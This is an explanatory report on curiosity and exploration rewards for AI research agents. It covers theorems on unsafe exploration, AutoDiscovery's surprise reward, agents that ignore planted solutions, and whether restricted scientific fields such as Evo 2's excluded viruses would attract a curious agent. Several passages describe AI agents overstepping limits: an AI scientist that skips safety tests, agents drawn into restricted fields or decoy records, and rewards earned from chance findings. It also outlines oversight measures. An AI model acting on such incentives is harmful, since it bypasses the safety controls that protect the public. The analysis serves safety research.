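The theorem applies to agents with a very strong guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent's expected future reward must approach the best possible from its current position. Even an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

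The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Then, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can't destroy itself incapacitated. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it became unable to do so.

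The proof begins by showing that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some course of action, such as opening a certain door, only five times, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Imagine a second environment, identical to the true one except that the sixth try brings maximal rewards forever. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it can't tell the two environments apart. In the second, it would miss the maximal rewards every time it passed the door, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in both environments must therefore keep trying the door, however many times it has already tried.

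If each try carries a 1% risk of destruction, an agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. With unlimited tries, its chance of survival is zero. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time.

No real program is this thorough. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proved, for environments without randomness, that no computable agent can satisfy the guarantee. The theorem also gives no timescale. It matters mainly for what designers should ask of an agent, because an agent guaranteed to do well eventually in every possible world must keep trying actions that may kill it.

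### Letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent should leave exploration to a party it can trust. In *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, Cohen wrote that "exploration isn't safe" and advised against it.

Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that works this way. Mentee sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. Otherwise it chooses whatever its current beliefs favour. They prove that Mentee's rewards eventually at least match the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control falls to zero. This probability falls because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn.

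A simplified version of Mentee was tested in 10-by-10 mazes where, on average, a fifth of the squares held traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which explored until they fell into traps. The method makes only the exploration safe, so Mentee could still walk into danger while acting on its own if it generalised badly from what it had seen.

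Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why some outside help is necessary. Suppose an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without more information, it can find out which is which only by trying one and risking permanently low rewards. They also object to asymptotic optimality as a standard, since it counts an agent as successful even after it has chosen the wrong action.

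Whenever their agent's situation is unlike any it has met before, it asks a mentor what to do instead of receiving a reward. They prove that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the mentor, goes to zero, and so does its rate of requests. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations, and progress may be slow in complicated environments. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, the bound on total loss after T steps grows as about T^0.95, which is barely slower than T.

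### An agent that stops exploring by choice

One reader of Cohen's post objected that people don't explore so exhaustively because they already know a lot, for example that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen answered that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The safe choice, he said, would be to slow down science in certain areas in case a discovery proves catastrophic. Rohin Shah, who was drafting a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, thought some exploration could be safe. A person can try an unfamiliar food without knowing whether it will taste good, as long as they are confident it isn't poisonous. Exploring this way requires a model good enough to rule out permanent harm, which an agent may not have for a room it has never seen.

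Another reader, Wei Dai, asked why designers shouldn't simply aim for a Bayes-optimal agent, one that maximises expected reward given its beliefs. Such an agent may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and the paper calls this reasonable. In the paper's example, the agent has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this moment never comes. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are averages per step.

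At the start, the agent assigns a 25% probability to the second action already giving a reward of 1. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from staying with the first action, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward. It then assigns a probability of about 99% to the second action never starting to give a reward. Another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent should take the first action from then on.

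Cohen replied to Dai that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with, and that almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had constructed an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior", which makes the agent believe that any departure from a chosen policy will very probably bring zero reward forever. The agent never discovers that this is false, because as long as it follows the policy, it sees the same things it would see if the belief were true.

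A dogmatic prior could in principle keep an agent out of the closed room, but Leike and Hutter's proof works only while the agent expects more than some small amount ε from obeying. Below that, it has little to lose by disobeying. In the paper by Cohen and colleagues, the Bayesian agent can stop exploring because the safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. For an agent whose only reward is the count-based bonus, the reward for the safe option shrinks with each visit. Suppose ε is 0.05, in which case disobeying is worth at most about 0.048. After 100 visits to each open room, another visit earns 0.0995, so the agent stays out of the closed room. After 10,000 visits, another earns only 0.01, which is below ε, and the proof no longer rules out that the agent will open the door.

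## Do today's AI research agents follow a curiosity reward?

A few AI research agents do, but most work towards a goal that people have set. The clearest exception is AutoDiscovery, which picks its own hypotheses and receives a reward when a result reverses a language model's prior belief (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025).

The user supplies a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. Several copies of a language model divide the work. One proposes an experiment, another states a hypothesis about the outcome, a third writes the analysis code, and others check the results. Every experiment is a statistical analysis of the existing data.

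### Measuring a belief before and after

AutoDiscovery first prompts the language model GPT-4o 30 times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, giving it only the hypothesis. The answers vary because the model samples its words at random, and AutoDiscovery uses the share of "true" answers as a measure of belief. After the experiment, it prompts the model 30 more times with the results included.

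If k of the first 30 answers are "true", the program represents the belief as a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, with parameters 1 + k and 31 − k. Its mean is (1 + k)/32. If k′ of the second 30 answers are "true", the program combines all 60 answers, and the new mean is (1 + k + k′)/62.

Suppose 24 of the first 30 answers are "true". The mean belief is 25/32, or 0.78. The experiment shows no sign of the effect, and only 3 of the next 30 answers are "true". The mean falls to 28/62, or 0.45. The Bayesian surprise (the information gain) is about 7.6 nats, or 10.9 bits.

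In the original version, the search received a reward of 1 if the mean crossed 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The example above earns 1, and so does a shift from 16 "true" answers to 14, which moves the mean only from 0.53 to 0.50. But if all 30 first answers are "true", the hypothesis earns a reward only if all 30 later answers are "false". The rule therefore made rewards easiest to earn when the model was almost undecided. A revision in February 2026 replaced this rule with a reward that grows with the change in the mean. The model now also chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and can decline to comment.

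The program has to combine the two sets of answers itself because the language model doesn't do it reliably. In one check, GPT-4o started with a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After the researchers gave it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief dropped to 0.51, as if it had held no earlier view. The explicit calculation gave 0.74.

### Choosing the next hypothesis

AutoDiscovery arranges hypotheses in a tree, with each new hypothesis branching from an earlier one. To decide which branch to extend, it scores each one with the slot-machine rule, using the branch's average reward in place of the average payout. A constant C sets the weight of the count-based term. With C = 1 and 25 visits to the parent, a branch with 1 surprise in 4 visits scores 1.52, higher than the 0.97 for a branch with 8 surprises in 20 visits.

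The score depends on past surprises and visit counts, not on a forecast of how surprising an untested hypothesis will be. The direction of the search also depends on which hypotheses the language model proposes after reading the earlier experiments in the branch.

### How surprising the findings were

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four other search methods that used the same reward and language model. AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more hypotheses that scored as surprising for the model, and it did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. With a newer model, o4-mini, a search without the count-based term did equally well, possibly because that model repeated itself less.

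Findings that surprise a language model are useful only if they also surprise people, so the researchers had three people rate each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. The raters held master's degrees or doctorates in science, engineering or mathematics, but weren't necessarily specialists in the subject of the data. About 67% of the findings from the Bayesian-surprise search surprised them, compared with 11% when the search instead used the model's answer when asked directly whether a hypothesis was surprising.

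The raters found the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful under every reward tested, with averages between 0.73 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The surprise reward led to more surprising findings, but people did not consider them more worthwhile.

### Could chance results earn the reward?

Nobody seems to have tested AutoDiscovery on random numbers, but its formulas suggest that it could earn rewards from them. Suppose a hypothesis describes an effect that doesn't exist, and 9 of the first 30 answers are "true". A conventional statistical test will still report an effect one time in twenty, or for about ten of 200 such hypotheses. If it reports one, and 27 of the next 30 answers are "true", the mean belief rises from 0.31 to 0.60 and the search earns a reward.

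The opposite error also earns a reward. A small sample can hide a real effect, and the model may then drop a correct belief. Most of the surprises on the 21 datasets were hypotheses that the model first believed and then rejected, though many of those rejections may have been right.

Repeating an analysis on the same data gives the same answer, so a single chance result can't keep surprising the agent as a noisy TV does. But the instructions to AutoDiscovery encourage it to study subgroups and build new variables, and there are almost endless combinations. Each one could produce a new surprise by chance. The agent might earn even more reward from a table of random numbers with realistic column names. The model would predict that income is linked to health, for example, and the data would contradict this and many other sensible predictions.

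An ideal reasoner would soon suspect the data and stop being surprised, but AutoDiscovery doesn't, because it measures the first belief from the hypothesis alone. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the system keeps scoring new hypotheses against its original beliefs, even when earlier experiments have made the result predictable. The paper's new search updates beliefs as it runs, filters out hypotheses that are no longer surprising and favours variety. It accumulated 30.62% more surprise on average across five domains, counting only surprises that remained after these updates.

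*Searching for What Matters* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It measured how well several systems recovered hypotheses that researchers had planted in data. AutoDiscovery recovered 38% of them, and 21% of its own proposals were correct. A language model that proposed hypotheses without analysing the data did almost as well, with 33% and 18%. The paper suggests that a search for surprise may favour an unexpected correlation over a real but unsurprising cause. The 79% of AutoDiscovery's proposals counted as incorrect may include real correlations that didn't match a planted cause.

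Statistical corrections for testing many hypotheses could remove some of the false findings. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies one to hypotheses that language models propose, though for text and image tasks rather than scientific research. If the correction were applied only after the search, the agent would already have spent its budget pursuing the false findings.

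### Agents and models with other rewards

Better-known systems leave the choice of topic to people. The AI Scientist runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve rewrites computer programs over many generations and keeps those that score best on a given test. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that both systems work within limits that people set. They can choose what to try next, but they don't decide which problem is worth solving.

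Recent training methods for research agents also rely mainly on task rewards. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) trains an agent in simulated laboratories, where it analyses an experiment, pays for a replication from a limited budget and decides whether a claimed effect is real. A verifier checks the decision. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) mainly rewards the quality of a finished research proposal, but also tries a reward for steps that introduce a new direction. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to curiosity. It proposes training a system to prefer some research steps over others, with information gain as one possible criterion alongside cost and risk.

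Other methods do use a curiosity bonus, but compute it from what the language model writes. *CDE*, which trains a model on mathematics problems, gives a larger bonus to answers that the model assigned a lower probability. The bonus is the average of −ln p over the words and word fragments in the answer, where p is the probability the model gave to each. If every p is 0.9, the bonus is 0.11, and if every p is 0.5, it is 0.69.

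An unlikely answer can also be nonsense. *CDE* therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so that a wrong answer cannot earn a positive total, and reduces the bonus's weight during training. The average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 48.2% to 50.6%, but there was no gain when the weight stayed constant. The bonus also helped keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy, because confident wrong answers received the smallest bonus and so were penalized most.

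This bonus rewards unusual writing, and the model can earn it without discovering anything about the world. *CDE* has a second bonus that is less open to this objection. Several networks predict the reward for a partly written answer, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions, much like the reward for disagreement among models. These predictions concern something outside the language model, but only whether a checker will accept the answer.

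### Sampling or investigating?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that today's language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity at all. One of them is Schmidhuber, who proposed the first curiosity rewards discussed here. They describe such agents as sampling from a fixed function. Raising the randomness, generating many answers or searching a tree changes how the agent samples, but the model's weights stay the same whatever it observes. They would reserve the word "curious" for a system that meets four conditions, with a fifth for open-ended research:

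1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions according to where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. It keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context, the limited amount of text that a language model can read at once.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

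In their example, two agents study a new material. The first generates many hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. The second, the only one that is curious in their sense, predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the experiment that best distinguishes the hypotheses, and uses the result in its next steps.

Researchers can test the conditions without looking inside the system. To test the third, they would offer the agent two actions that are equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. This preference should disappear when they remove the curiosity signal. To test the fourth, they would clear the agent's context but keep its stored notes. Its predictions should stay accurate after this reset, but get worse if the notes are erased too.

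By this standard, Amayuelas and colleagues regard AutoDiscovery as one of the few systems in which expected learning guides the next action. It stores results in its tree but does not update the language model. It comes closer than the others to meeting the fifth condition, although people still supply the data. Amayuelas and colleagues seem somewhat generous on the third condition, because AutoDiscovery scores a branch by averaging its past surprises. That average works as a forecast only if related hypotheses tend to be about equally surprising.

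An obvious objection is that language models do learn during a task. Through in-context learning, their predictions often become more accurate as results accumulate in the context, even though the weights don't change. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions, with some limitations. They answer that it doesn't make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement is lost when the observations no longer fit in the context.

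The second part of the answer is weaker, because many agents already write notes to files and the paper allows that stored hypotheses could count as a lasting improvement. The case against current agents therefore depends mostly on the third condition, which concerns their behaviour.

### Agents that ignore what they find

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question, whether agents investigate useful things they weren't looking for. The researchers placed the complete solution to a task in the agent's working environment. In two sets of programming and computer tasks, the solution was a file called solution.sh. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars, it was a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers recorded how often three models saw the solution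 and how often the models opened or ran it.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The Terminal-Bench figures came from a prompt that told agents to investigate every file they found. With a plain prompt, the model gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs instead of 37%. It also used the solution more often when it reasoned more, going from 11% of Terminal-Bench runs at the lowest reasoning setting to 37% at the highest. Giving agents a file-editing tool improved their results on SWE-Bench but made them less likely to open the solution.

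Engländer and colleagues had a language model check whether agents that saw a solution but didn't use it wrote anything afterward suggesting they suspected a trap. It found no such case in any set of tasks. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of these agents never mentioned the solution. Adding a read-first instruction to the filename made no difference, but when prompted to find and run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs. The researchers also tried three kinds of extra training to make agents more curious, and none worked.

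These agents had a task to finish and no curiosity reward. The results are good evidence that language models don't become curious in this sense just from training on large amounts of text or on completing tasks. They are weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it could choose its own subject. The models also date from 2025, and the gain from extra reasoning suggests that newer ones may notice more.

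### Adding curiosity to a language model

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing third condition with in-context learning. They used two networks. The first has fixed weights and predicts the results of experiments from the earlier results in its context. The second chooses the experiments and trains on a curiosity reward computed from the first network's predictions.

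Their main reward compares two predictions of each later result, one made with the current observation in the context and one with it hidden. If the observation raises the predicted probability of a later result from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward for that result is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = 0.47. The total over all later results measures how much the observation helped predict them.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a limited number of such predictions equals information gain in every environment, because one observation can help predict the next without teaching anything general. For example, seeing a robot at a door makes it easier to predict that it will be near the door a moment later, even for an observer who already knows exactly how the robot moves.

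The problem disappears if each result depends only on the chosen experiment and on fixed facts that the agent is trying to discover, as is roughly true of many scientific experiments. The expected reward is then never higher than the information gain, and it approaches the information gain as the number of later experiments grows. A second reward, which measures how much better the network would predict the same result if the experiment were repeated, is on average never lower than the information gain.

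The researchers tested these rewards in three tasks: measuring an unknown surface with noisy and quiet patches, playing the code-breaking game Mastermind, and working out how potions transform stones. An agent rewarded for plain surprise did very well at Mastermind under the normal rules. The researchers then added noise by picking one colour and replacing it at random whenever the agent used it in a guess. The surprise-seeking agent now did worse than random guessing, while agents with the other two rewards still did well. The potion task gave a similar result. In the surface task, the surprise-seeking agent learned to measure the noisy patches, so its reward rose during training while its knowledge of the surface got worse.

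So a predictor that learns only from its context can support a curiosity reward that ignores noise. But these predictors were small networks trained in advance on many versions of the same problem. General-purpose language models are often poorly calibrated, and a reward based on their predictions would include their calibration errors.

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary language models to learn the rules of a text game in which water makes seeds grow and grown plants feed young animals. The system has three parts. The Statistician, a small language model, predicts what will happen next. The Scientist, a second copy of that model, writes hypotheses about the rules, and the program tends to keep those that improve the Statistician's predictions. The Experimenter, a simple network, chooses actions and receives a curiosity reward.

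The researchers compared three curiosity rewards with random actions in eight runs of 400 rounds each. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predictions no better than those made with no hypotheses.

| Reward | Moving onto an object | Growing a plant | Growing a large herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress, averaged by type of event | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
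| Learning progress on each event | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| None (random actions) | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Learning progress, which handles noise better in theory, did worst on the harder events. Its estimates for single events were too erratic, and the agent spent most of its time moving around. Prediction error worked well partly because the game describes complicated events in longer sentences, which are harder for a language model to predict. Levy and colleagues don't expect this pattern to hold in more complex environments.

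The hypotheses also didn't generalize when the researchers reworded the game's messages. The Statistician failed at every event that involved growing something, probably because many of the hypotheses quoted examples in the old wording. Amayuelas and colleagues still count WorldLLM as an example of their first four conditions.

Newer work has trained agents to choose what to study. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) compared a trained research agent, MIRA-AC, with an untrained version on 100 tasks. Each task gave the agent a limited number of simulated experiments to discover a physical law. The trained agent scored higher on 65 tasks and lower on 26. According to a language model's review of the records, the trained agent ran an experiment to distinguish between explanations in 28% of tasks, compared with 15% for the untrained agent. It also repeated small variations of a failing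 idea less often, in 23% of tasks compared with 51%. Perfect scores rose only from eight to ten, so most of the benefit came from partly correct laws.

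## Would restricted scientific fields attract a curious AI research agent?

A restricted field would probably attract an agent that estimates in advance how much it could learn there, but an agent that responds only to rewards it has already received would probably ignore the field or soon lose interest. Unlike the images on a noisy television, results in a real science follow patterns, so an agent would earn curiosity rewards for them even if those rewards ignore noise.

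How strongly a restricted field attracts the agent also depends on the kind of restriction. Developers can withhold data from the agent, or regulators can ban an experiment for everyone. The agent can also have the relevant knowledge but not be allowed to use it.

### Withheld data, forbidden experiments and barred knowledge

When developers withhold data about a field, other people know things that the agent doesn't. Any observation from that field that reached the agent would earn a large prediction-error reward, which would shrink as the agent learned. But an agent that gets no data from the field makes no prediction errors there, so it earns no reward and can only estimate what it is missing. A language model that has read about the field could make such an estimate, but one trained only on other subjects might give no sign that the field exists.

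An experiment forbidden to everyone has no known result. Linguists, for example, can't raise children without language to see whether they would invent one. The question still has an answer, and theories disagree about it. If four theories are equally likely and the experiment would show which is right, its expected information gain is two bits. Tossing a coin the agent knows to be fair has an expected information gain of zero.

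Permitted research can reduce this attraction. For example, studies of deaf children who grow up without a sign language give partial evidence on the question the forbidden experiment would test. If such evidence raised the probability of one theory to 97% and left the other three at 1% each, the expected information gain from the forbidden experiment would be only 0.24 bits.

Ethics committees enforce many of these limits today. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that these committees may face many more proposals once AI systems write them. It also recommends that an independent AI overseer screen any genetic sequence that an agent sends to a cloud lab, which makes or tests things to order. In its example of a breach, an AI scientist trying to be efficient skips safety tests outside the body and goes straight to testing on animals. Such an agent would breach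 a limit without any curiosity reward, so a test of curiosity rewards has to separate their effect from that of ordinary pressure to finish a task.

Language models are often trained on text about subjects they are also trained not to discuss. *Forbidden Science* (2025) tests models with questions on dual-use science, which can serve both helpful and harmful purposes, and compares different developers' restrictions. One motive for the benchmark was a rule that barred discussion of chemical methods for recycling plastic because the same chemicals might also do harm. Whether a topic is restricted can therefore depend as much on a company's policy as on the subject.

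The agent would earn little by recalling facts it already knows, since it would learn nothing, but an untried experiment in the same field could still be informative. A reward based on unusual wording might behave differently, because the bonus in *CDE* is larger for answers to which the model assigns a low probability, and training a model to refuse makes the barred answers less likely. The formula predicts that if this training cut the average probability of each word from 0.5 to 0.05, the bonus would rise from 0.69 to 3.0 before *CDE*'s cap reduced it, but this is not an observed result.

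The table compares these cases with a random process. Its entries describe the reward for results the agent obtains or expects to obtain, and an agent that stays out of the field receives none of it.

| | Prediction error | Count-based bonus | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data withheld from training | High at first, then falls as the agent learns | Full bonus, because the agent has no earlier visits | High at first, then fades | High if the agent's hypotheses disagree about the data |
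| Experiment forbidden to everyone | High if the result is hard to predict from known theory | Full bonus for an experiment the agent has never run | High if the result improves later predictions | High if theories predict different results |
| Knowledge the agent has but may not use | Low for known facts, higher for untried experiments | Low for familiar material, high for actions the agent has rarely taken | Close to zero for known facts | Close to zero for known facts, higher for open questions |
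| Truly random process | Stays high | Falls if outcomes repeat, stays high if they never do | Zero on average, apart from errors in measuring it | Zero once the agent knows the odds |

Prediction error is the least useful of the four for telling a restricted field from noise, because it can be the same for both on the first visit. The agent would need further visits to tell them apart.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

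Researchers have measured how withholding data affects a scientific model. The Arc Institute worked with NVIDIA and several universities to build Evo 2, a model that reads a DNA sequence and predicts the next letter. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes how they trained the largest version on 9.3 trillion letters from all the main branches of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi) but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

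The exclusion was a safety measure, and the researchers checked whether it worked. They first measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between at each position. A model that gives DNA's four letters equal probability has a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's perplexity was consistently higher on 512-letter stretches from viruses on a US government list of dangerous agents than on viruses that infect bacteria.

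The probabilities that Evo 2 gave to changed protein sequences from human viruses did not correlate with 18 sets of laboratory measurements of how well the changed proteins work. On nine similar datasets for bacterial proteins and six for human ones, Evo 2 did about as well as the best models built specifically for proteins.

The researchers also gave the model part of a viral protein to complete. It did essentially no better than chance at recovering the rest, although it completed well-conserved genes from six other species, including humans, with high accuracy. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a 2026 follow-up article, repeats that the output for dangerous viral proteins is "effectively random" and adds that more capable models will need further safety work.

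High perplexity alone doesn't show that there is anything to learn. Any model's perplexity on random DNA letters would stay at 4 or above, however much similar data it trained on. Better evidence comes from ESM3, a protein model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points out that excluding viral proteins from ESM3's training data noticeably reduced its performance on virus-related tests. Excluding pure noise would not have had this effect, so Evo 2's errors on these viruses come mostly from missing training data.

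A model can learn about something missing from its training data if the data covers close relatives. The woolly mammoth wasn't in Evo 2's training data either, but the model's internal features still picked out the coding parts of a mammoth gene and the gaps between them. The training data did include the African elephant, a close relative. The developers left out the viruses as a whole group, so the model had few close relatives of them to learn from. A restricted field would likewise keep most of its novelty only if the permitted fields around it revealed little about it.

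Evo 2 is not an agent and receives no curiosity reward. If someone computed a prediction-error reward from its output, the excluded viruses would score high, and so would random DNA. A learning-progress reward depends on changes in the error, which stays the same while the viruses are left out of the training data. An agent with this reward would place no value on either the viruses or random DNA until it had reason to expect that one of them was learnable.

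### A proposal to control access to biological data

Evo 2's developers chose for themselves which data to exclude. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University explains that such developers are making their best guess, because there is no expert guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk. Pannu and other researchers worked with Bloomfield and Berke on a proposal to supply that guidance. At a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls.

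The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much the data would be expected to help an AI system acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data falls in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. The levels above it cover certain data on viruses, and the highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to people. The controls would apply to newly created data and become stricter at each level. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a shorter version published in *Science*, calls for governments to reassess the restrictions regularly.

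For the more sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments. Approved scientists bring their programs to the data, the computers log what the scientists do, and only checked results leave. Under such an arrangement, the field would be partly open to a research agent. The agent could make some observations under supervision, and its uncertainty would fall slowly.

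One suggested control is for data providers to plant decoys, which are fake records that legitimate work would have little reason to open, so that opening one signals possible misuse. But a curiosity reward gives an agent a reason to open records simply because they look unusual. Decoys might therefore catch a curious agent with no harmful purpose, and investigators would have to work out whether the intruder meant harm.

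Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on the assumption that a model needs a certain type of data to gain the matching ability. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses reproduce, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If models generalise far enough from permitted data, the levels will need revision. Such generalisation would also make a restricted field less attractive to the agent, because it would have less left to learn there.

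Controls on data can also delay useful work. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a researcher at the University of Virginia praises the proposal but wonders how it would have worked early in the pandemic. The proposal would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so a field that was restricted could open to a research agent within days.

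### How quickly a field would lose its appeal

Suppose an agent's error in predicting results in a field is

a + b/(n + 1)

where n is the number of experiments it has run there. The number a is the noise floor, the error that no amount of data removes. The number b is the part that the agent can learn to avoid. Learning progress is a difference between two errors, so a cancels:

b/(n + 1) − b/(n + 2) = b / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

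| Experiment | Error beforehand | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | a + b | b/2 |
| 2nd | a + b/2 | b/6 |
| 10th | a + b/10 | b/110 |
| 100th | a + b/100 | b/10,100 |

The first experiment in an untouched field removes half of the reducible error, and the first ten remove about 91% of it. A random process has no reducible error (b = 0), so its learning progress is zero from the start. With irreducible error a = 0.25 and reducible error b = 1, a prediction-error reward would fall from 1.25 on the first experiment to 0.26 on the hundredth and would never drop below 0.25. An agent with that reward would be attracted at first mainly by what it could learn, but the noise would keep it in the field after it had little left to learn.

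The noise floor cancels only if the reward uses the plain difference between errors. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* uses the difference between their logarithms, so noise reduces the reward. The reward for the first experiment is ln 2 = 0.69 in a field without noise, but only 0.29 in a field where a equals b. An agent with this reward would therefore prefer a restricted field with little noise to a noisier one.

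An agent with free access would therefore lose interest fairly soon, unless new questions kept arising in the field. Suppose a new question arises after every ten experiments, and each starts with its own reducible error of b. The agent would then earn an average reward of about 0.09b per experiment while new questions kept arising, roughly 900 times its reward for the hundredth experiment on a single question.

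For an agent that stays outside, the first experiment is still worth b/2.

### Why the attraction might be reliable

Restricted fields could still attract a curious agent that is protected against noise, because they contain real patterns. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would assign probabilities to theories and use them to suggest informative experiments. The paper adds a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical suggestions, which is needed because informative experiments aren't always acceptable. The paper presents a design rather than a test of one, but its reasoning applies to any agent that chooses experiments by how much it would learn from them.

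An agent that never enters a field also can't get used to it. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes a simulated agent that normally moves on after it has satisfied its curiosity about a target. Without that feature, the agent visited only one target in each trial. The comparison is loose, because this agent could reach its target and a planner shut out of a field can't, but in both cases nothing satisfies the agent's curiosity.

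Expected learning progress can also decline in permitted fields as an agent experiments in them. For example, an agent might face 1,000 equally promising fields, one of them restricted, and always run the experiment with the greatest expected learning progress. That expected progress is b/2 for the first experiment in each field and only b/6 for the second. Without the restriction, the agent would therefore try every field once before returning to any of them, and would enter the restricted field by its 1,000th experiment at the latest.

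Under the restriction, once the agent has run one experiment in each of the other 999 fields, an experiment in the restricted field is worth three times as much as one in any permitted field. After nine experiments in each permitted field, or 8,991 in total, it is worth 55 times as much. With many permitted fields, the restricted field takes longer to stand out, but it still does.

An agent may also enter a restricted field without choosing it as a subject. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tasks in which the user intends harm from tasks with harmless goals in which the agent takes dangerous steps or explores dangerous options. A reward for learning could make the second case more common, because when an agent studies a permitted subject close to a restricted one, the most informative next experiment may belong to the restricted subject.

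### Why it might not be

The example of the 1,000 fields assumes that experiments answer questions without raising new ones, but real research often does both. If each first experiment in a permitted field raises half a new question on average, the 999 fields supply 1,998 first experiments in total. If it raises 0.9 new questions, they supply 9,990. If it raises one or more, the expected supply is unlimited. The agent could then always find a permitted experiment worth b/2, and the restricted field would at best tie with it.

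A curious agent could still choose the restricted field if its questions were more valuable than those in other fields. But restricting a field doesn't make its questions more valuable. Governments and companies restrict subjects because they are dangerous, not because they are unusually informative. Some dangerous subjects may well be informative, but many harmless ones are too.

A well-enforced restriction also gives the agent very little to react to, so an agent that learns from past rewards will soon stop asking, as it would at the locked door. But Tang and colleagues describe how an agent can get stuck trying one strategy after another with a tool that keeps failing, because it can't tell that success is unlikely. An observer could mistake this loop for curiosity about the restricted field.

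Language models may also bring an aversion to harmful work into their research. *SafeScientist* (2025) presents a system of agents designed to consider risk while they plan. In one sample discussion, an agent acting as experiment designer proposes that the protocol forbid exploring any use other than treatment. Another agent, assigned to defend against misuse, requests an immediate ethics and safety review of any data that suggest a possible weapon. This shows that agents can raise such concerns, but not how often the concerns change the agents' actions or whether they would persist after training on a curiosity reward.

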